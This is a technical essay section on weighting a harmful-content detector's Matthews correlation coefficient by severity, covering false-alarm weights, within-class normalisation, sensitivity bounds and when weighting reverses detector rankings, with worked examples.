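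Multiplying every weight by the same positive number k leaves the score unchanged. Each cell of the confusion matrix is multiplied by k, so the numerator is multiplied by k². The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals, so it is also multiplied by k². For example, tier weights of 1, 10 and 100 with benign items at 1 give the same score as tier weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with benign items at 0.01. Anyone choosing weights therefore has to justify the ratios between them, but doesn't have to define how much harm one unit represents.

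This holds only if the benign weights change too. If the harmful weights in the example were ten times as large and the benign weights stayed at 1, A's weighted MCC would fall from 0.49 to 0.25 and B's from 0.94 to 0.84, even though both detectors made the same decisions. The harmful content B missed would weigh 280 instead of 28, while the benign content it correctly passed would still weigh 882. Harmful content would therefore make up a much larger share of the weight B left unflagged.

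A weight also counts when the detector is right, because it belongs to the item. It is added to the hits if the detector flags the item and to the misses if it does not. B's weighted precision is 0.975, compared with an unweighted 0.818, because the hits now total 702 units instead of 81 while the false alarms stay at 18. A reader who mistook the weighted figure for the share of B's flags that are correct would expect two or three wrong flags in a hundred, but moderators would see 18.

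Severity weights apply to hits and misses alike, which keeps the total weight of harmful items at 730 for every detector. If only misses were weighted, on the grounds that a caught threat does no harm, that total would depend on the detector's own errors. On the same thousand items, harmful content would make up 37% of the total weight for A and 11% for B, so their scores, 0.27 and 0.75, would no longer be correlations over the same population (own calculation).

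Benign items need weights as well. If their weight were zero, false alarms and correct passes would drop out of the matrix, the denominator would be zero, and the coefficient would be undefined. A weight of 1 still sets how much benign items count relative to harmful ones. In the example, it makes each false alarm count as much as a missed mild item, and each missed critical item count as much as 100 false alarms.

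### What a false alarm should weigh

A suitable weight for an item is the harm a wrong decision on it would do, minus the harm a right one would do. For a benign item, that is the harm done by flagging it. Researchers often treat this harm as constant. For example, the cost-weighted F1 in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* gives every false alarm a weight of one.

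A low, constant weight is reasonable for some content. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the example of advertisers who want to place ads beside harmless posts. An overcautious detector excludes some of those posts, so the advertisers lose opportunities to advertise.

A false alarm on a plea for help can do far more damage. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves, as *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out. Meta's *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* (2019) explains that Instagram allows some posts about self-harm because blocking them could stop friends and family from noticing that someone needs help. According to Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, experts have advised the company to leave a livestream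 up when the person on it states an intention to attempt suicide. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) makes a conceptual argument that an abrupt refusal can itself harm a distressed user, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Filters do make errors of this kind. *The Average Patient* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models played psychiatric patients on a cloud platform with a self-harm filter. In one direct test, the filter blocked all four attempts at a sentence denying any history of suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-injury. It let through denials that did not mention the subject by name. Four attempts is a small sample, but in free interviews the filter also removed 78.8% of one model's answers to the question about suicidal thoughts.

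False alarms can also cluster on benign content that matters to the people posting it. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. It blocked up to 89.5% of benign examples that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, and on some datasets it let through up to 94% of hateful messages. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) warns that wrongly flagging African-American English can silence its speakers and prevent counter-speech. If every benign item weighs 1, a detector that blocks such posts scores the same as one that blocks an equal number of trivial ones.

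Suppose that 10 of the 900 benign items in the example are pleas for help, each with a weight of 50, so that blocking two of them is as bad as missing one critical item. Suppose also that six of these pleas are among B's 18 false alarms and none are among A's. B's false alarms then weigh 312 instead of 18, and its weighted MCC falls from 0.94 to 0.70. A's rises from 0.49 to 0.53 because it correctly passes all ten pleas, which now carry more weight. B still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin.

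The right benign weight depends on what happens after a flag. Deleting a post or ending a conversation cuts a person off, while sending the post to a moderator takes a few minutes of the moderator's time. For this reason, the newspaper moderators who worked with Weber and colleagues saw little harm in false alarms. A false alarm that only shows a helpline number might do almost no harm. The same detector could therefore need different benign weights in two parts of one product.

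Google researchers set different priorities for misuse detection in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes probes, small classifiers that look for malicious requests in a language model's internal activity. To set the probes' thresholds, the researchers weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts 10 times as heavily as the miss rate and 25 times as heavily as the false-positive rate on hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble malicious ones. They accepted occasional flags on hard negatives. A plea for help is a hard negative for a self-harm detector, so copying these weights would give the least protection against false alarms to the people whom false alarms hurt most.

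Those ratios can't go directly into a weighted confusion matrix, because they apply to error rates, not to individual items. If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, a rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate affects about 1,000 times as many prompts as the same rise in the miss rate. Weighting the false-positive rate 10 times as heavily therefore makes one missed attack count about 100 times as much as one false alarm on an ordinary prompt (own calculation, ignoring hard negatives). So a scheme that gives more weight to the false-positive rate may still treat each miss as worse than each false alarm.

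### One cost per class or one weight per item

Cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost, usually assigns one cost to each type of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table that gives the cost of each decision for each true class, and recommends the decision with the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, a detector should flag an item when

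probability of harm ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the penalty for a miss is ten times the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. Multiplying both penalties by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so the decision depends only on their ratio.

In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) turn that ratio into a score called weighted accuracy, which weights each positive item by the cost of a miss and each negative item by the cost of a false alarm. In their example, 20 of 100 items are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.80 but a weighted accuracy of about 0.3. Another classifier, which finds 15 of the 20 positives and raises 30 false alarms, has a lower accuracy of 0.65 but a higher weighted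 accuracy of 0.71.

However, no single cost ratio between misses and false alarms can favour Detector B over Detector A, because A misses 11 items and B misses 19, with the same number of false alarms. The weighted MCC also favours A if the 730 units of harmful weight are spread evenly, at 7.3 per item, with A scoring 0.88 and B 0.81 (own calculation). The total harmful weight is the same as before, so B scores higher only when critical items weigh more than mild ones.

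Elkan also allows costs to differ from item to item, and illustrates this with credit card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss, and refusing a fraudulent one counts as a $20 gain because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, but a $5,000 payment if it is at least 2.3% (own calculation). A moderation system could likewise flag a possible bomb threat at a lower probability than a possible insult.

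Researchers may hold the cost of a false alarm fixed even when the cost of a miss varies. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) describes a fixed cost as a reasonable assumption, but adds that it could vary with the friction a cardholder experiences. This friction is comparable to having a plea for help blocked, though much less serious.

For a simple error rate, weighting items is equivalent to assigning costs to errors. In the example, A's errors weigh 452 in total and B's weigh 46. Dividing these totals by the 1,000 items gives the average cost per item, and dividing them by the total weight of 1,630 gives a weighted error rate, so the two measures always rank detectors the same way. Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe based a training method on this equivalence in 2003. A learner that minimizes ordinary errors on suitably weighted data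 also minimizes cost on the original data. The equivalence does not hold for the MCC, whose denominator also depends on the weight of correct decisions, so a weighted MCC is not a cost even when its weights are derived from costs.

How useful item weights are depends on how much class averages misrepresent a classifier's errors. Lombardo and colleagues split the total weight of those errors into the number of errors times the average weight for their class, plus the deviation of the actual total from that product. In the example, the average harmful item weighs 7.3, so A's 11 misses should weigh about 80 in total and B's 19 about 139. They actually weigh 434 and 28. The deviations are larger than the difference the averages predict and reverse it, so A's misses are more severe in total than B's.

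Their own experiments used real customer charges and credit records to simulate two business problems, predicting which customers would leave and which would default. Weighted accuracy, calculated from average costs, usually ranked classifiers much as the true total cost did, even though individual costs varied widely. It became unreliable when a very small group of customers dominated, roughly when 2% or fewer brought in 60% of revenue or more. When the dominant group was at least 5% of customers, the agreement remained fairly strong.

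Averages fail in the example, although by that standard they should be adequate when 5% of harmful items hold 68% of the harmful weight. They fail because Detector A's miss rate depends on severity, with 5% of mild items missed and 80% of critical ones. Lombardo and colleagues simulated classifiers that flagged customers at random, so expensive customers were no more likely to be missed than cheap ones, and the deviations tended to cancel out. When the miss rate depends on severity, the deviations do not cancel, however many items the test set contains. If the miss rate were the same in every tier, weighted recall would equal ordinary recall, and one weight for the whole harmful class would be enough. A team can check whether the rate varies by reporting recall for each tier before choosing weights.

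## Does the robustness survive once cases are weighted by harm?

Only part of the robustness survives. A detector that flags items at random still scores about 0 on average, and small changes in the weights still produce small changes in the score. But the coefficient now depends on the share of weight that is harmful, not the share of items, so large severity weights can make a balanced test set imbalanced.

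### Chance still scores about zero

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, call a constant baseline perhaps the most important non-trivial property of a measure. A measure has a constant baseline if random flagging earns the same average score regardless of the true labels and the number of items flagged. The ordinary MCC and balanced accuracy have this property, while accuracy and F1 do not. The definition excludes detectors that flag everything or nothing, whose MCC is set to 0 by convention, with or without weights.

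To see what weights do to random flagging, it helps to rewrite the numerator of the weighted MCC:

numerator = (total benign weight × harmful weight flagged) − (total harmful weight × benign weight flagged)

If every item is equally likely to be flagged, the two products in the numerator have the same average, so the numerator averages exactly 0 for any set of weights.

The denominator complicates this slightly. When all items weigh the same and the number of flags is fixed, the denominator is fixed too, so the ordinary MCC also averages exactly 0. With unequal weights, the denominator depends on which items are flagged. Suppose a harmful item weighs 8, two benign items weigh 1 each, and a detector flags one of the three at random. It scores 1 if it flags the harmful item and −0.67 if it flags either benign one, for an average of −0.11 (own calculation).

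Gösgens and colleagues also define an approximate baseline, which requires only that a measure give its chance score when every cell of the confusion matrix holds its expected value. The weighted MCC always meets this requirement because its numerator is 0 in that case. The gap between the approximate and the exact baseline shrinks as the test set grows, unless a few items hold most of the weight.

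A few heavily weighted items also make chance scores vary more. In the thousand items that Detectors A and B screened in the previous section, five critical items account for 500 of the 1,630 units of weight. A detector that decides each item by a fair coin toss averages exactly 0, because swapping heads and tails reverses the sign of the score. But the standard deviation of its score is about 0.16 with the weights and 0.03 without them. About one time in 32, it flags all five critical items and scores around 0.36. The ordinary MCC would have the same standard deviation as the weighted score on a test set of about 41 items (own calculation).

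scikit-learn describes a score of 0 as "an average random prediction". That description still fits the weighted score, but the word "average" carries more of the meaning. A weighted MCC of 0.2 on these items could easily be luck, whereas an ordinary MCC of 0.2 could not.

Even an approximate baseline is useful, as a comparison with weighted F1 shows. With the same weights, a detector that flags all thousand items has a weighted F1 of 0.62, while detector A has only 0.57 because it misses most of the critical items. Weighted MCC ranks A higher, at 0.49 compared with 0 for the detector that flags everything (own calculation).

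### Weighted prevalence takes the place of prevalence

The ordinary MCC falls when harmful items become very rare. The weighted MCC depends in the same way on weighted prevalence, the harmful share of the total weight. The two kinds of prevalence have a simple relation when written as odds:

**weighted prevalence / (1 − weighted prevalence) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × (average harmful weight / average benign weight)**

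In the example of A and B, one item in ten is harmful, so the odds of harm are 1 to 9. Harmful items weigh 7.3 on average and benign ones weigh 1, so the weighted odds are 7.3 to 9 and the weighted prevalence is 0.45.

The table shows the effect of weighting on a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. These rates are the same for mild and critical items, so weighting changes only the balance between the classes. One item in a hundred is harmful, and each benign item has a weight of 1 (own calculation).

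| Average weight of a harmful item | Weighted prevalence | Weighted precision | Benign share of the unflagged weight | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.999 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 33 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 891 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 9,801 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Moderate weights on harmful items offset their rarity. With an average weight of 11, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.89, about what the detector would get if a tenth of the items were harmful and all items had equal weight. The score barely changes between average weights of 11 and 99, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

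The detector is no better than before, and more than half of its flags are still wrong. A platform that reports a weighted MCC of 0.89 should therefore also report its ordinary precision.

Beyond that range, the classes become imbalanced again, this time with benign items as the rare class by weight. At a weighted prevalence of 0.99, the detector misses 10% of the harmful weight, and this missed weight is about ten times that of all the benign content it correctly passes. The large majority of unflagged weight is therefore harmful, which lowers the score to 0.28.

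Even so, a classifier can't raise its weighted MCC above 0 by always predicting the class with more total weight. Flagging everything would give a weighted accuracy of 0.99 here, but a weighted MCC of 0.

The reversal also affects the choice of threshold. Holzmann and Klar found that the classifier with the highest MCC misses more of a class as that class becomes rarer. The MCC treats both classes alike, so when benign items are the rare class by weight, maximizing it leads to more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detector's recall from 0.90 to 0.99 and its false-positive rate from 0.01 to 0.20. With an average harmful weight of 9,801, its weighted MCC rises from 0.28 to 0.59. With all weights equal, the same change would cut its MCC from 0.65 to 0.19 (own calculation). The lower threshold may suit someone who considers a harmful item 9,801 times as important as a benign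 one. But anyone who chose large weights only to separate critical items from mild ones is also accepting, perhaps unknowingly, false alarms on a fifth of ordinary posts.

Much smaller weights cause the same problem on a balanced benchmark. If the harmful items in a test like Hu's, where half the items are harmful, had an average weight of 7.3, as in the example of A and B, the weighted prevalence would be 0.88. The detector in the table would then score 0.71, compared with 0.89 before weighting (own calculation). On traffic with 1% harmful content, the same weights would raise its score from 0.65 to about 0.88. So the same severity scale can raise a detector's score on live traffic and lower it on a benchmark, even though its error rates are the same in both places and in every tier.

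Test sets with equal prevalence can also differ in weighted prevalence, which depends heavily on how many critical items they include. In the example, weighted prevalence would fall from 0.45 to 0.32 if three of the five critical items were mild, and rise to 0.58 if five of the mild items were critical. The detector in the table would score 0.91 on one of these sets and 0.88 on the other (own calculation). The difference is small because both sets lie in the flat middle range. A few more critical items would lower the score more on a half-harmful benchmark, where the weights have already pushed weighted prevalence above that range.

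### Normalising the weights within each class

A simple remedy is within-class normalisation, which rescales the weights so that they average 1 among harmful items and 1 among benign items. Each class's total weight then equals its number of items, so weighted prevalence equals ordinary prevalence. In the example, the benign weights already average 1. Dividing the harmful weights by their average of 7.3 gives about 0.14 for a mild item, 1.4 for a serious one and 13.7 for a critical one.

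Particle physicists have long rescaled weights in this way. *TMVA*, the guide to a software toolkit for separating signals from background in collision data, explains that simulated events can arrive with very large or very small overall weights. By default, the software therefore rescales the weights to an average of 1 per event, separately for signal and background. The rescaling is meant to keep an arbitrary input scale from distorting the analysis, and severity scales are often just as arbitrary.

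A measure that calculates a separate rate for each class has the same protection automatically. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' weighted recalls. Multiplying every weight in one class by ten doesn't change this average, because the factor cancels within that class's recall.

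In one illustration, a classifier gets 95% of the majority class right. In the minority class, it gets 95% right in a group that makes up nine tenths of the cases, but only 10% right in the smaller group. Ordinary recall for the minority class is 0.865, which largely hides the failure in the smaller group. Weighting the two groups equally lowers recall to 0.525.

Maxson and colleagues also tested whether such weights make a score more informative about small groups. On one collection of benchmark datasets, they compared balanced accuracy on the whole test set with its value when the minority class contained only its largest or only its smallest group. Across datasets, the unweighted score correlated at 0.95 with performance on the largest group and 0.19 with performance on the smallest. With weights based on the true groups, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.59. The published p-values imply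 that only eight datasets went into these figures (own calculation), and the weights reflected how small each group was, not how harmful. Still, the result suggests that weights can make a score reflect a neglected part of a class without giving that class more influence overall.

For Detectors A and B, normalisation also separates two effects that the fully weighted score mixes together (own calculation).

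| | Ordinary MCC | Weighted MCC, normalised within classes | Weighted MCC, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Detector B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The change from the first column to the second is due entirely to which harmful items each detector catches. A loses 0.35 because it misses most of the critical items, and B gains 0.09 because it catches all of them. The change in the last column is due to weighted prevalence rising from 0.10 to 0.45. This hardly affects A but adds another 0.05 to B's score, mainly because B's false alarms now have little weight compared with its heavily weighted true positives. Normalisation avoids this and keeps B's weighted precision at 0.84, close to its ordinary precision of 0.82.

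The prevalence test in *Performance metrics in machine learning* holds the two rates fixed and does not cover other kinds of shift in the data. Uneven severity weights change both the class mix and the rates, so we cannot attribute the full change in a detector's score to imbalance.

After normalisation, the weights no longer set the overall trade-off between misses and false alarms. Before it, a false alarm weighs the same as a missed mild item and a hundredth as much as a missed critical one. Afterwards, it weighs about seven times as much as the mild item and a fourteenth as much as the critical one. One more false alarm would lower B's normalised score by 0.004, while one more missed mild item would lower it by 0.001 (own calculation). The normalised score therefore penalises wrongly blocking a harmless post more than letting an insult through, although nobody decided that it should.

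A platform also cannot correct it by raising all the harmful weights by the same factor. If every harmful weight were ten times larger, normalisation would remove the factor of ten, and A and B would still score 0.49 and 0.89. The implied trade also shifts with the mix of severities in the test set. If two of the 100 harmful items were critical instead of five, the average harmful weight would fall to 4.3, and the normalised weight of each critical item would rise from 13.7 to 23.

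Two alternatives avoid some of this. *TMVA* offers a setting that makes the total weights of signal and background equal. For detectors, this fixes weighted prevalence at 0.5 on every test set, and A and B would score 0.47 and 0.94 (own calculation). These scores are comparable across datasets, but they have the same weakness as the balanced MCC when harm is rare. The other alternative keeps the original weights and uses the modified MCC of Holzmann and Klar, whose added constant limits the effect of an extreme class balance. With that constant at 0.1, the detector that scored 0.28 at a weighted prevalence of 0.99 would score 0.66 (own calculation).

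Whether to normalise the weights depends on what they mean. If a platform has compared harmful items with false alarms and stands by the ratio, normalisation discards that ratio, so the platform would do better to keep the weights and publish the weighted prevalence beside the score. But many severity scales, such as mild, serious and critical, only compare harmful items with one another. Without normalisation, the arbitrary numbers assigned to those levels would also affect how much false alarms count. Normalisation is the safer default for such scales, provided the platform also reports the false-positive rate.

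### Small changes in the weights

Severity weights are judgements, and two careful people might give the same threat weights of 90 and 100. Cortez and Krishnamoorthy present theorems meant to show that such differences matter little. According to their abstract, if the weights change by at most ε, the two-class coefficient changes by at most a factor of ε, and its multiclass versions change by a factor of ε². The general conclusion is right, because the weighted MCC varies continuously as long as the weights stay positive. But two small examples show that the stated rates are wrong.

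Their two-class bound multiplies the coefficient by a quantity that shrinks with ε, so a score of 0 would have to stay at 0 after any small change in the weights. A detector that flags one of two harmful items and one of two benign items has an MCC of 0 when every item has weight 1, because each cell of the confusion matrix holds 1. If the weight of the correctly flagged harmful item rises to 1.1, the numerator becomes 1.1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.1 and the denominator becomes √(2.1 × 2.1 × 2 × 2) = 4.2. The MCC is now 0.024, so the bound fails (own calculation). A bound of this form cannot work for any quantity that passes through 0, because any change from 0 is infinitely large in relative terms.

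The two-class bound also depends on the scale of the weights, although the MCC does not. For example, expressing every weight in thousandths of a unit would change the bound.

The multiclass theorem concerns detectors with more than two labels, such as safe, controversial and unsafe. If the change in the score really shrank with ε², a weight error ten times as large would have a hundred times the effect. Suppose a classifier assigns labels 1, 2, 3 and 1 to four items whose true labels are 1, 2, 3 and 3. With equal weights, the multiclass coefficient is 0.7000. Raising the first item's weight by 0.01 gives 0.7005, and raising it by 0.1 gives 0.7048, so a change ten times as large has about ten times the effect (own calculation).

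Two readings alone would not refute the theorem, which allows a constant in front of ε² that could be large. The exact formula for this example does. When the first weight is 1 + ε, the coefficient is

(7 + 4ε) / √[(10 + 4ε)(10 + 6ε)]

For small ε, this is close to 0.7 + 0.05ε. Whatever the constant, 0.05ε is larger than that constant times ε² when ε is small enough. The proof uses a lemma that applies the same ε² limit to changes in a weighted variance, but a variance also changes in proportion to ε. In the example, the variance of the true labels, summed over the three classes, rises from 0.6250 to 0.6256 and 0.6306 (own calculation).

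Standard statistics supplies a correct rate. An influence function describes how much a statistic moves when one observation gains a little weight. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) derives it for the correlation coefficient by writing the correlation in terms of five averages and differentiating. For the weighted MCC, let T be the distance of an item's true label from the weighted mean label, measured in standard deviations, and let C be the same distance for the detector's decision. Adding a small weight to the item then gives (own rearrangement)

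**change in MCC ≈ (added weight / total weight) × [T × C − MCC × (T² + C²) / 2]**

In the two-class example, T and C are both 1 and the MCC starts at 0. Adding 0.1 to a total weight of 4 gives a predicted change of 0.025, close to the actual 0.024. The effect is proportional to the added weight's share of the total, so the units no longer matter.

This formula also leads to a guarantee that can replace the faulty ones (own derivation). The bracket equals (1 − MCC) × (T + C)²/4 minus (1 + MCC) × (T − C)²/4. Averaged over all items by weight, each of these two terms comes to (1 − MCC²)/2. If every weight changes by at most a small percentage, the MCC therefore changes by at most that percentage times (1 − MCC²). Adding up many small steps gives a limit for larger changes:

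**If no weight rises or falls by more than a factor f, then (1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC) rises or falls by at most a factor of f².**

If every weight in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.1, detector A's weighted MCC would stay between 0.41 and 0.56 and B's between 0.93 and 0.95, even with the errors arranged in the worst possible way. Errors of this size therefore could not reverse the detectors' order. The range is narrowest for good detectors because they make few mistakes for the weights to enlarge. Real changes will usually be smaller than these worst cases. For example, if one critical item that A missed is weighted 110 instead of 100, A's score falls by about 0.005 (own calculation).

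The guarantee requires positive weights. A perfect detector scores 1 however small the weights on harmful cases are, but if those weights are all 0, its score is 0 by convention.

It also offers little protection against disagreement over severity tiers, whose weights differ by factors of 10 or 100. Maxson and colleagues deal with uncertain group membership by giving each item its expected weight, the probability-weighted average of its possible weights. Applied to severity, this would nearly double the weight of a comment with a 99% chance of being mild and a 1% chance of being critical, from 1 to 1.99. Moving a single item to another tier can also visibly change the whole score. If annotators decided that the only critical item Detector A caught was mild, A's weighted MCC would fall from 0.49 to 0.41 (own calculation).

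## When does weighting change which detector ranks first?

Weighting can change which detector ranks first in two ways. If the detectors catch different kinds of harm, severity weights change their recalls by different amounts. The weights also raise weighted prevalence, which makes misses count for more relative to false alarms. This can reverse the order of two detectors even if each detector's recall is the same for mild and critical items. But if one detector does at least as well as another on every severity tier and on benign content, no severity scale can rank the other above it.

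### When detectors catch different tiers

Detectors A and B, from the running example, each raise 18 false alarms on 900 benign items. A catches 14 more mild items than B, while B catches two more serious ones and four more critical ones. If a mild item weighs 1, a serious item s and a critical item c, the detectors catch these total weights:

- A: 76 + 12s + c
- B: 62 + 14s + 5c

Subtracting one from the other shows that B catches more weight when

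**2s + 4c > 14**

Because the false alarms are equal, this inequality also determines which detector has the higher weighted MCC. The total harmful weight is the same for both detectors, so the one that catches more of it has the higher weighted recall. The score rises with weighted recall when the false-positive rate F and weighted prevalence p stay fixed. If q is the share of weight flagged, weighted recall minus F equals (q − F)/p, so the score is proportional to (q − F)/√(q(1 − q)). Its slope has the same sign as q(1 − F) + F(1 − q), which is positive whenever q lies between 0 and 1 (own derivation).

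With equal weights, the left side of the inequality is 6, so A leads, but modest severity weights reverse the order. If serious items weigh the same as mild ones, B leads once a critical item weighs more than 3. If serious items weigh 2, that threshold falls to 2.5. Even a scale of 1, 2 and 3, which treats a credible threat as only three times as bad as an insult, puts B ahead by 0.83 to 0.82. On the scale of 1, 10 and 100, the left side is 420, so reasonable disagreement about the exact weights would not change the order.

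### When weighted prevalence rises

Detector C, from the first section, has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Suppose Detector D has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and each detector's recall is the same in every severity tier. On 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, C misses 20 harmful items and raises 9 false alarms, while D misses 5 and raises 45. Severity weights cannot change either detector's recall, but they still reverse the detectors' ranking (own calculation).

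| Average weight of a harmful item | Weighted prevalence | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, gives a formula for MCC that helps explain the reversal. It uses only recall (r), the share of benign items left unflagged, and the odds of harm, p/(1 − p). With f for the false-positive rate, and for scores above zero, it rearranges to

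**1 / MCC² = [ r(1 − f) + f(1 − r) + r(1 − r) × odds + f(1 − f) / odds ] / (r − f)²**

A larger value on the right means a lower score. Weighting every harmful item by w multiplies the odds by w, so the r(1 − r) term grows and the f(1 − f) term shrinks. C has an r(1 − r) of 0.16, compared with 0.0475 for D, so extra weight on harmful items makes C's weakness count for more and D's false alarms count for less.

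Setting the two scores equal gives a quadratic whose only positive solution is odds of 0.216, or a weighted prevalence of about 0.18. The unweighted odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The crossover weight, at which the detectors tie, is therefore 0.216 / 0.111, or about 1.95 (own calculation).

The crossover weight depends on how common harmful items are in the test set. The detectors always tie at the same weighted odds, so the rarer harmful items are, the more weight they need to reach those odds. At a prevalence of 0.01, the crossover weight is 21, and at 0.001 it is 216. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, D leads even without weighting, and giving harmful items more weight keeps it ahead. An average harmful weight of 10 could therefore reverse the ranking of the same two detectors on one test set but not on another.

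The two effects look different on a graph that plots each detector's false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its recall on the vertical axis. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows that points with the same MCC lie on an ellipse whose shape depends on prevalence. When detectors catch different tiers, severity weights move the points up or down. When weighted prevalence changes, the points stay in place but the ellipses change shape, so the detector that had the higher MCC can end up with the lower one.

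Li also tested how prevalence affects the ranking of trained models, using records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom reoffended. By removing people from one class and adding them to the other, Li created datasets with prevalences from about 8% to 83%, then ranked five machine-learning models and a random guesser on each. Under MCC, the variance of a trained model's rank was between 0.59 and 1.25, so a model typically moved about one place from its average rank. Under F1, the variance was between 1.26 and 2.21.

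However, these figures do not isolate the effect of the formula. Rankings under balanced accuracy, whose formula ignores prevalence, varied about as much as those under MCC, with variances between 0.60 and 1.31. The models' error rates also changed with the data, and recall fell almost to zero at the lowest prevalence.

### Finding the cause of a reversal

Normalising the weights within each class keeps weighted prevalence equal to ordinary prevalence, so any reversal in ranking that remains must come from differences in which severity tiers the detectors catch. Calculating the weighted MCC with and without normalisation shows whether a reversal comes from those differences or from the change in prevalence.

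The table includes another invented detector, E, which misses two of the 100 harmful items, one mild and one critical, and raises 27 false alarms. The comparison of C with D uses an average harmful weight of 10, and the other two comparisons use tier weights of 1, 10 and 100 (own calculation).

| Detectors | Ordinary MCC | Weighted, normalised | Weighted, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.84 and 0.79: A leads | 0.49 and 0.89: B leads | 0.49 and 0.94: B leads |
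| C and D | 0.83 and 0.78: C leads | 0.83 and 0.78: C leads | 0.80 and 0.90: D leads |
| C and E | 0.83 and 0.86: E leads | 0.83 and 0.79: C leads | 0.82 and 0.84: E leads |

Normalisation leaves B ahead of A. But D overtakes C only because weighted prevalence rises, so normalisation restores their original order.

For C and E, the two effects work against each other. When the weights are normalised, E ranks below C because of its one critical miss. Without normalisation, the higher weighted prevalence makes C's 20 misses count more and E's extra falsealarms count less, so E ranks first again. E is first on both the ordinary and the fully weighted scores, so someone who compared only those two might conclude that severity made no difference.

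The effects can also reinforce each other. With normalised weights, B could raise up to 194 false alarms, instead of 18, and still rank ahead of A. Without normalisation, it could raise 470, more than half of the benign items (own calculation). A platform may decide that catching four more critical items is worth blocking hundreds of harmless posts, but it should do so knowingly.

### When the order cannot change

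If one detector's recall is at least as high as its rival's in every tier, and its false-positive rate is no higher, it ranks at least as high under any severity weights. This is because weighted recall is an average of the tier recalls, so the detector's weighted recall is at least as high as its rival's, and the weighted MCC rises with weighted recall and falls as the weighted false-positive rate rises. If benign items have different weights too, the detector must also do at least as well on each group of benign items for this to hold. A detector that is better overall but blocks more pleas for help could still rank below its rival.

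People who compare classifiers by these two rates already accept the unweighted version of this rule. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, observe that all such people will prefer a classifier that gets more of both classes right. They add that few would risk choosing between two classifiers when each does better on a different class, because the choice then depends on the application.

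Severity weights never fall from a milder tier to a worse one, and this allows a weaker condition. With mild items at 1, the weight a detector catches can be written as

all harmful items caught + (s − 1) × serious and critical items caught + (c − s) × critical items caught

Neither multiplier is negative if s is at least 1 and c is at least s. A detector therefore keeps its lead on every such scale if it raises no more false alarms than its rival and catches at least as many critical items, serious and critical items combined, and harmful items in total (own derivation). It may catch fewer mild or serious items if it makes up for them with worse ones. B meets every condition except the last, catching eight fewer harmful items in total than A, so A leads when the weights are equal but loses to B once they rise moderately.

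### How often the leader changes in practice

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2026) provides evidence from real language models, though the models screen research papers for systematic reviews, not harmful content. It also weights whole classes instead of single cases. The problem resembles moderation because relevant papers are usually rare, and a systematic review tries to gather all of them, so wrongly discarding one usually does more damage than keeping an irrelevant one for a person to check.

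Madeyski and colleagues multiply TP and FN by a weight w (10 by default), leave FP and TN unchanged, and apply the usual MCC formula. Because every relevant paper gets the same weight, recall does not change, and the weights affect the ranking only through weighted prevalence. Normalising the weights within each class would return them all to 1, so every ranking reversal they report would disappear.

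The largest dataset they reanalysed comes from *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025). It covers 24 published reviews in software engineering and 34,528 papers, with the human reviewers' screening decisions as the true labels. Huotala and colleagues gave each paper's title and abstract, along with the review's inclusion criteria, to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

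Madeyski and colleagues found that ordinary and weighted MCC ranked different models first in 12 of 22 reviews (55%). Two more reviews contained no excluded papers, which leaves MCC undefined. In all 12 cases, the model ranked first by weighted MCC had the higher recall. The crossover weights ranged from 1.1 to 6.4, with a median of about 2.7.

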